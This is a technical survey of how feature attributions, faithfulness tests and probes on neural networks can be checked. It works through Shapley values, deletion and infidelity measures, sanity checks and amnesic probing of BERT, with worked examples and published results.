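Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both sides are right, but about different tasks. They recommend interventional scores, which are "true to the model", for finding out what a particular bank's model does with an application, and observational scores, which are "true to the data", for learning about the world from a model.

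They tested this on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's input features by score, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. In the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one did.

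The loan result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test favored the interventional ranking by design. For a linear model, the interventional score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the model's coefficient and μᵢ is the feature's average value. This is exactly how much the model's prediction changes when one sets xᵢ to its average. The gene experiment is better evidence, because the 40 genes were fixed independently of either score. But changing the score was not the only way to improve the result there. Interventional scores also did better when Chen and colleagues trained a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

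Interventional scores reflect what the model uses, while observational scores also reflect what the inputs carry information about. The two kinds of score can lead to opposite mistakes in a fairness audit. Chen and colleagues found that observational scores gave body mass index credit in a mortality model that didn't include it, and suggest that such scores could reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude from these scores that the model uses the attribute itself.

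Neither kind of score shows how the prediction would change if an applicant changed something in real life, since a new job may affect income, savings and debts together. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal model of how the input features affect each other to separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. The user has to know enough about these relationships to build the causal model.

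### What a score leaves open about nearby inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) prove that, for a large class of methods, it isn't safe to infer from a positive score on income that a higher income would help, or from a score near 0 that income makes no difference. People often make both inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* paper on cancer trials, in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near 0 that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

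Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference inputs. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The user wants to know how the output behaves as input feature j varies within a distance δ of its present value. There are two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises (g₀) or that it falls (g₁). The user sees only the scores and picks one hypothesis by any rule, which may involve chance. The theorem has two assumptions:

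- The input feature can vary over an interval that extends beyond the neighbourhood on both sides, and some of the reference values lie in the part of the interval outside the neighbourhood.
- The possible models include every function that follows g₀ or g₁ inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition if g₀ and g₁ are themselves made of linear pieces.

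Specificity is the probability of keeping g₀ when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting g₀ when g₁ is true, each in the worst case over models. The theorem is that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, so the two add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

An attribution method that satisfies completeness can give a feature the same score whether a slight increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose income is the only input feature, with a reference value of 0 and a value of 1 for the applicant. In model A, the output equals the income. In model B, the output rises to 2 at an income of 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at an income of 1. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 for the applicant, so completeness requires a score of +1 in both. But a slightly higher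 income would raise the output in A and lower it in B. In a third model, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 at an income of 1, so the score is 0 even though the output is falling steeply at that point. The same problem arises in models with more input features, because a model may ignore all of them except income, and linearity then requires the same score as before.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is different from what the theorem shows. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity, and their scores correctly account for the difference between f(x) and the reference output. But we can't infer from this difference how f behaves near x.

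The theorem is about the worst case, and models like B may rarely arise from training. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limitation. They prove that for the simple models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a suitable reference and the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and checked the scores against the networks' outputs on slightly altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments, both at telling whether increasing an input feature would raise the output and at finding the input features to which the output was sensitive. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images, where each input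 feature was a single pixel.

The theorem still leaves ways to answer precise questions about a model reliably. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the question is about a small enough change, the gradient is reliable. In other cases, the user can run the model on nearby inputs and check the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten pixels of a possible watermark, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting an effect, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of input features varied together, so this isn't practical for a whole image.

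### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked how often these differences matter in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly cared about which input features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and didn't expect the numbers themselves to match.

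The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, the researchers compared the 11 words each method scored highest. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of these words in the same position.

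On images, how closely two methods agreed depended on what counted as an input feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

The formulas explain some of this disagreement. On the tables, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures slopes, and the second measures contributions relative to a reference. These can differ even in a simple model. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1,10), the slopes are 3 and 1, while the contributions relative to (0,0) are 3 and 10. Both results are correct, and which one to use depends on which quantity someone wants.

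Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer, and about another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Matching intuition only shows that an explanation is plausible, and a faithful explanation of a biased model may well look wrong. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, 7 relied on personal rules of thumb, 5 had no way of resolving them, and only 2 suggested measuring faithfulness. The samples are small, and the study didn't test whether people chose well.

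Later researchers have tried to remove the disagreement or to explain it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it. This may produce a simpler model, but it doesn't help anyone understand the original one. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), methods that satisfy the standard axioms tend to produce similar scores, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the value function, the reference, the path and the neighbourhood, and want researchers to report these along with the scores.

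Disagreement can arise even with a single method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when input features are strongly correlated. With the copied input, for example, two training runs could produce equally accurate models, one using x₁ and the other using x₂. A faithful ranking would have to change between runs. Using the same ranking for both models would be wrong about one of them, unless the two features were tied, which would make the ranking incomplete.

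### The "principal reasons" for refusing a loan

US creditors who refuse a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses one US bank's proposal to select these reasons by the input features' average Shapley contributions relative to reference inputs. Suppose income gets a score of −0.2 on the probability of approval, so the notice lists income first.

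The score on income means exactly that if we replace the reference applicant's details with the real applicant's, one at a time, replacing the income lowers the probability by 0.2 on average over all possible orders. Anyone with access to the model can check this. The gradient and LIME scores have equally exact meanings. The gradient is the slope at the applicant's present income, and the LIME score comes from the best linear formula for a certain set of altered applications. Whether any of these claims is true doesn't depend on a theory of representation.

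People will use the looser statement "Income was the most important reason" for different purposes. The applicant probably wants to know whether earning more would have changed the decision. The score can't settle this, so the bank should run the model with a higher income and whatever else would change with it. An auditor may want to know whether the model uses income at all. A nonzero score proves that it does, as long as the removal was interventional and the calculation exact, but income can score zero even when the model uses it.

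A bank that agrees to measure faithfulness still has to choose a measure. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can rank the same two explanations of a decision in opposite orders.

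## How can an input attribution be checked against the model?

A bank can give an applicant a convincing reason for refusing a loan and still be wrong about what its model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers were confusing two properties. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. A second network trained to imitate explanations that people have written will probably produce plausible ones, but nothing ensures that they reflect the original model's calculations. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when, for example, a judge relies on it to understand a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending.

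Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the highlighted words with words that people marked as relevant is also a poor test, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should show the mistake.

An explanation can also help its users without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

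A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model. Most tests run the model on altered inputs and check whether its outputs match what the explanation implies.

### Removing the important inputs

If a word is important, removing it should change the output. Deletion tests apply this idea to a whole ranking. In a version for images by Samek and colleagues (2017), the experimenter overwrites the highest-ranked square of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, then the next, and records how far the score of the predicted class has fallen after each step. Shanklin and colleagues write the result, called the area over the perturbation curve, as

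AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [s(x) − s(x without its k highest-ranked parts)]

where s is the score, L is the number of steps and k runs from 0 to L. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so it has a high average.

The film classifier gives "not good" an 80% chance of being negative. If "not" ranks first, the experimenter deletes it first, which lowers this chance to 10%, and then deletes "good", which leaves an empty text at 50%. The drops from the original 80% are 0 before any deletion, 0.7 after the first and 0.3 after the second, and they average 0.33. If "good" ranks first, deleting it leaves "not" at 60%, so the drops are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and they average 0.17. The ranking that puts "not" first therefore scores better on this test.

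Insertion tests do the reverse, starting from an empty text or a blurred image and restoring the highest-ranked parts first to see whether the score rises early. Adding "not" and then "good" raises the chance of "negative" from 50% to 60% and then to 80%. Adding "good" first lowers it to 10% before "not" raises it to 80%. The two tests agree in this example.

Some explanations pick out a set of inputs without scoring them. Researchers call such a set a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures for a rationale R:

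- Comprehensiveness is s(x) − s(x without R). It should be high, because removing what the model relied on should lower the score.
- Sufficiency is s(x) − s(R alone). It should be low, because R on its own should support nearly the same score.

The networks that calculate AND and OR both output 1 on the input (1,1). Suppose the rationale is x₁ and removed inputs are set to 0. Removing x₁ leaves (0,1), and keeping only x₁ leaves (1,0). AND is 0 for both of these inputs, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 1. OR is 1 for both, so both measures are 0. The rationale therefore has the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency for AND, and the reverse for OR.

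Both measures are correct. x₁ is necessary but not sufficient for the AND network to output 1, and sufficient but not necessary for the OR network. Anyone who offers "x₁" as the explanation has to say whether they mean that it is necessary or sufficient.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify, without endorsing, an assumption behind tests that erase inputs, that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. AND and OR both violate this assumption. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that when both inputs to OR are true, a deletion test makes the input deleted first look useless and the one deleted last appear responsible for the whole output.

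Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It treats the list of scores φ as a forecast. If someone changes the input from x to x − I, the forecast drop is φ·I, which is each score times the change in its input, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast:

INFD = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Lower infidelity is better. E is the average over the changes the experimenter chooses to try, and that choice can determine which attribution scores better. For AND at (1,1), the gradient gives each input a score of 1, while Shapley values give each 0.5. If the experimenter removes one input at a time, the output drops by 1 each time. The gradient scores predict this exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The Shapley values are off by 0.5, so their infidelity is 0.25. If the experimenter always removes both inputs,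 the output still drops by 1. The Shapley values then predict the drop exactly, but the gradient scores predict a drop of 2, so their infidelity is 1.

To prove that these three measures can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues compared three lists of scores for a model with four inputs. The model outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing only the first input lowers the output by 12, only the second by 3, only the third by 2, and only the fourth by 1. They used these single removals to calculate infidelity, and treated the two highest-scoring inputs as the rationale for the other two measures.

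| Scores of the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list scores best on one measure. The first gives the exact effect of removing any single input, but scores worst on the other two measures. Its top input has a large effect when the other inputs are present, but keeping only its top two inputs gives an output of just 1.

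### Inputs that the model has never met

These tests have the same drawback as interventional Shapley values. They run the model on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike its training data. For example, deleting "good" from "not good" leaves "not", and the classifier's 40% for this text may depend more on how it handles strange texts than on the word "good".

A removal test may not reveal that an attribution is misleading, because many attribution methods also alter inputs. If the method and the test both replace pixels with grey, their results can match perfectly on how the network responds to grey patches and still be misleading about how it responds to ordinary photographs.

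*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the highest-ranked parts of every image, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. The new network has seen deleted patches in training, so if it does badly, that is probably because the deleted parts held information it needed, not because the patches were unfamiliar. On several large image datasets, many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

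However, this result describes the retrained network rather than the original. Zhou, Booth and colleagues describe a model that uses only x₁, where a different model could be just as accurate using only x₂. The correct attribution assigns all importance to x₁. After the experimenter removes x₁, the retrained model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test. This is bound to happen if x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. ROAR is therefore better at showing whether the highlighted inputs carry information that the remaining ones lack than at showing which inputs a particular model uses.

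Another solution is to train the model being explained on incomplete inputs from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. In training, they replace a random share of the tokens in each text with a special mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, usually without any mask tokens in its training data.

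Madsen and colleagues require two things of a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance (agreement), and those interventions must put the model only into states its training has prepared it for (validity). Replacing a word with the mask token meets the validity condition by design.

Masking a word may give it a different score than deleting it would, because a mask stands for a word that the model doesn't know. If we mask "not" in "not good", we compare the review with an unknown word followed by "good", which could have been "very good" or "not good". If we delete "not", we compare the review with "good". Both comparisons are reasonable.

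It is also less certain that Steerling-8B's own input scores are valid than that simple masking is. Madsen and colleagues calculate these scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask token as the reference. They say the model trained on the states along the path from the mask to the actual word. But the training they describe uses whole masks and whole words, and the points in between are mixtures of the two. The scores may still be accurate. One could test this by masking words one at a time and checking whether the scores predict the changes in output, but the four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues track across model sizes concern the model's internal concepts instead.

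This approach doesn't help someone who has to audit an existing model, because the masking has to be added during training. An earlier version adds it while fine-tuning an existing model, which takes less training but still produces a different model from the one that made the original decisions.

### Randomising the network

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used it on saliency maps, which display the scores of an image's pixels as a picture. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers set by training, with random ones, working from the last layer back to the first and making a new map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it serves as a null model (researchers test sparse autoencoders in a similar way). A map that stays the same throughout can't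 be explaining anything the network learned.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to highlight whole regions of an image. Guided Backpropagation did badly. It resembles the plain gradient but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through the network, and its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. With shuffled labels the maps did change, but they still gave positive scores to most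 of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

Even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, and ranking the pixels by absolute score gave a similar order to the original. But the signs of the scores had changed, and the rank correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The gradient multiplied by the input behaved the same way.

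This can happen because both methods give black pixels a score of 0 whatever the weights are (Integrated Gradients does this if the reference is black). A white digit on a black background will therefore show up in the map of almost any network, trained or not.

Whether Guided Backpropagation should have failed the randomisation test is disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports experiments in which the test's outcome depends on the data. If an image contains only one object, a good map of a trained network will highlight that object, but so will an edge detector, so the similarity between them is hard to interpret. The experiments therefore used images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit. One network was trained to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object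 the network was trained to recognise, and their maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network. On this evidence, the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer either method.

These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. They don't account for the earlier images, for which its maps didn't depend on the weights, so a user would still need to know which kind of image they have.

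Passing the test is weak evidence that a method credits the right pixels. A method that shifted the gradient map ten pixels to the left would credit the wrong pixels but still pass, because its maps would change with the weights as much as the originals do. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier, finds that its maps change a good deal when its weights are random, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

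Some tests instead check that an explanation stays the same when it should. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one by Kindermans and colleagues, who shift all the inputs by a constant and check whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. This requirement doesn't suit every kind of score. For example, a contribution measured relative to a black image should change when the whole image gets lighter, unless the reference gets lighter too.

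### Planting the right answer

An attribution would be easier to check if we knew in advance which inputs the network used. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built a dataset and models for which the relative importance of certain input features was supposed to be known. Yang found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features.

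Even with a dataset designed for the purpose, it can be hard to know which attribution is correct. In a later dataset of this kind, the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird, so its designers expected a correct attribution to highlight only the background. But when Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on it, the model was accurate when given either the background or the animal alone. An attribution that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct.

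To solve this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and reassigned the two labels at random, so that the bird no longer gave any clue to the label. They then altered part of every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or changing its brightness. A network could now predict the labels only by detecting the alteration. A network that ignored it would have less than a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right.

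A correct attribution should then fall inside the altered area. On unaltered images it should fall where the alteration would have been, because a network can also recognise a negative image by its missing watermark. The measure is the share of all attribution that falls in this area:

Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over the area / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. It should be near 100% for a correct method, whereas random scores would on average give a share equal to the area's share of the image.

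Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained 100 networks, of which 70% were more than 95% accurate on the test images. They tried the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP on these networks. No method consistently assigned close to 100% of its credit to the altered area. SHAP did best, but when the altered area covered 40% of the image, it assigned that area an average of only 69%. The rest went to pixels that by themselves carried no information about the label.

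Their result casts doubt on calling the quantity each method calculates "importance", though they don't deny that each method calculates its own formula correctly. A doctor treats that quantity as importance when using a map to check whether a model relies on a hospital's watermark.

The correct attribution is more certain for some planted alterations than for others. A network can detect a watermark from the watermark's own pixels, but to detect that a region is unusually bright, it may have to compare the region with its surroundings. A correct attribution would then give the surroundings some of the credit, even though they don't predict the label on their own. It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary networks, which may combine many weak clues instead of relying on one decisive clue. A method that misses a planted watermark is a poor choice for finding real ones, but a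 method that finds it might still do badly on a network that doesn't rely on such a shortcut.

### What "faithful" leaves open

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have come to incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is the most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues offer an explanation. They break a test of faithfulness down into three choices:

- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs to set beside the original,
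- the assessment rule, meaning which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour, and
- the aggregation rule, meaning how to combine the results into one number.

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is A[ℓ(ω)], where the comparisons ω come from a distribution ν, ℓ assesses each one and A combines the assessments. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight published tests in this way. Six of them look like this:

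| Test | Comparisons | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score falls | One comparison |
| Deletion (AOPC) | The input without its top 1, 2, 3, ... parts | The score falls | Average |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | A blurred image with its top parts restored | The score is high | Average |
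| Infidelity | The input after various chosen changes | The forecast change is close to the real one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of parts replaced | Sets with higher total attribution cause larger drops | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and deletion use the same assessment rule and differ only in what they compare. Doubling every attribution score would leave the faithfulness correlation unchanged but worsen a perfect infidelity result.

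Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "this explanation is faithful" is incomplete until someone has made all three choices. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and accuracy needs a definite claim, which a rationale or a list of scores doesn't supply. People can read the rationale "x₁" as "the output depends on x₁" or as "x₁ is enough for this output". They can read a list of scores as a forecast, a ranking, or a way to select the top few inputs.

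Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both calculated exactly for the AND network and still give opposite results, so their disagreement can't be explained as error in measuring a single quantity. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, including what to put in place of a removed input, could either introduce measurement error or change what is being measured. For example, a grey patch is an imperfect way to test a claim about the absence of an object, but it introduces no such error if the claim is about grey patches.

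People could also disagree more deeply about which facts an explanation has to match. One person might require that the network's internal calculation run through the highlighted inputs, while another might only require that removing them lower the score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the published tests don't differ in this way, because they all judge an explanation by the model's outputs. They reach this conclusion partly because they consider only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. They leave out ROAR because it changes the model, and they would have to leave out tests that randomise the weights for the same reason. Their argument from the incompleteness of rationales and scores is stronger, since it doesn't depend on which tests they selected.

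Two auditors who disagree about whether an explanation is faithful may only mean different things by "faithful". Suppose one auditor of the AND network calls the rationale "x₁" faithful and the other calls it unfaithful. If they spell out what they mean, both should accept that removing x₁ changes the output and that x₁ alone doesn't preserve it. They then have no remaining disagreement about the model. The example is therefore a reason to specify faithfulness claims more precisely, more than it is a reason to think that opposite verdicts on the same claim can both be right.

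More than one claim is still worth making, and the choice depends on what someone wants to do. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a watermark needs to know whether removing it changes the output, while shortening an application form requires knowing which answers are enough for the model to reach its decision. The law and the notice's purpose limit which claims can be given as reasons on a credit-denial notice.

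It is harder to agree on how to combine the test results. Suppose a list of scores forecasts 99 of 100 changes perfectly and is badly wrong about the last. The list does well on average but fails a worst-case rule, so two auditors who know all 100 results could still disagree about whether the scores are faithful enough. Jacovi and Goldberg expected something like this, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always differ from it on some inputs, and a determined critic can usually find one. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or range of inputs than ask whether it is simply faithful or not. This is a kind of pluralism about how much error people should tolerate.

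Their own definition of faithfulness refers to the model's reasoning process. Tests on outputs can assess that process only under an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This can be false even for very small networks. One network might calculate OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and another might take the larger of the two inputs. Their outputs are identical whenever the inputs are 0 or 1, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness give the same results for both. Telling the networks apart on those inputs would require looking at their activations.

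## What does a probe or concept vector show?

Researchers usually examine a network's activations with a probe. To look for negation in the film classifier, they would label a set of reviews as containing a negation (z = 1) or not (z = 0), run them through the unchanged network, and record one layer's activation h for each. A linear probe then estimates

P(z = 1) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the labels, and the researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new reviews. The list w is a direction, so a linear probe measures the activation along a direction and compares the result with a threshold. A probe can also be a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which can combine several directions in more complicated ways.

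A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on the language model BERT. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, was 93.5% accurate, but always guessing the most common label would have been 86.1% accurate. Their probe for grammatical relations was 76.0% accurate against a baseline of 11.4%, so it had extracted far more information.

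### How much of the work did the probe do?

A probe can beat the baseline even if the network hasn't computed the property. If an activation preserves every detail of the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any property from it, just as it could from the input itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Their real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. The network's training can't have prepared its activations for these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, an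 early language model:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the large MLP could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large MLP did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

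Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. When they replaced ELMo's layers with untrained ones on top of the same word vectors, the probe was still 96.3% accurate, but its selectivity dropped to 20.6.

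A control task only tests for the shortcut it was built around. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control is too unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single label in the control. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores worse even if it ends up accurate, which reduces the need to tune its size by hand.

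Researchers can design controls for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when transplanted into another run. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

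### Information the network doesn't need

A probe that passes these controls still shows only that information is available. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks carry information that is useless for their task. They trained a network to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using about 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help the network choose an answer. They trained a comparison network on the same number of ordinary pairs.

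A probe then predicted the tense of new sentences from each network's activations. In one design, it was 82.8% accurate on the past-tense network and 82.9% on the comparison network, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for whether the subject or object was singular were similar. The probe's accuracy therefore did not show which network had been trained on a task where the property varied.

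Most of this information came from the word vectors, which had been trained before the experiment. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63% for both networks. That is still above chance, so the networks also learned some information that their task didn't require.

Ravichander and colleagues showed this more clearly with an artificial task, in which networks had to say whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, perhaps because they have less room for irrelevant information.

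These networks meet Harding's first condition, information, but there is no evidence that they meet the second, use. The same gap between information and use exists in brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

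### Removing what the probe found

Amnesic probing is one way to test for use. Elazar and colleagues wanted to know which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it relied on from every activation. For a single direction w of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

which measures 0 along w. They then trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did better than guessing the commonest label. BERT's last layer then had to predict words from the altered activations.

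Removing any directions may worsen BERT's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If that worsens performance just as much, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy in a setting where it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (baseline) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
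|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes could detect the beginnings of phrases quite well, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal (p = 0.87). Six is a small sample, but the phrase result alone shows that a probe can easily detect information that BERT's last layer does not use.

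BERT may still use phrase boundaries, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have done so. The result also depends on the task. When the word BERT had to predict was masked, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing information at random lowered it to 57.3%.

The method worked less well for grammatical relations, where it removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions. This left so little information that removing random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them, grammatical relations and fine-grained parts of speech. By the method's own standard, there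 was no longer any evidence that BERT used either property.

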